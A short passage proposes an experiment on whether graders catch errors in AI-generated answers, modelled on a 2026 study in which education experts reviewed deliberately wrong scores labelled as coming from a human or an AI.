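The experiment on graders suggested earlier could model its materials on *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* In that study, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. For graders, wrong answers that differ only in polish would serve the same purpose. The experiment should include some questions that graders can check in a minute and others that they can't, because the success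 in the flight simulation depended on gauges that anyone could read.
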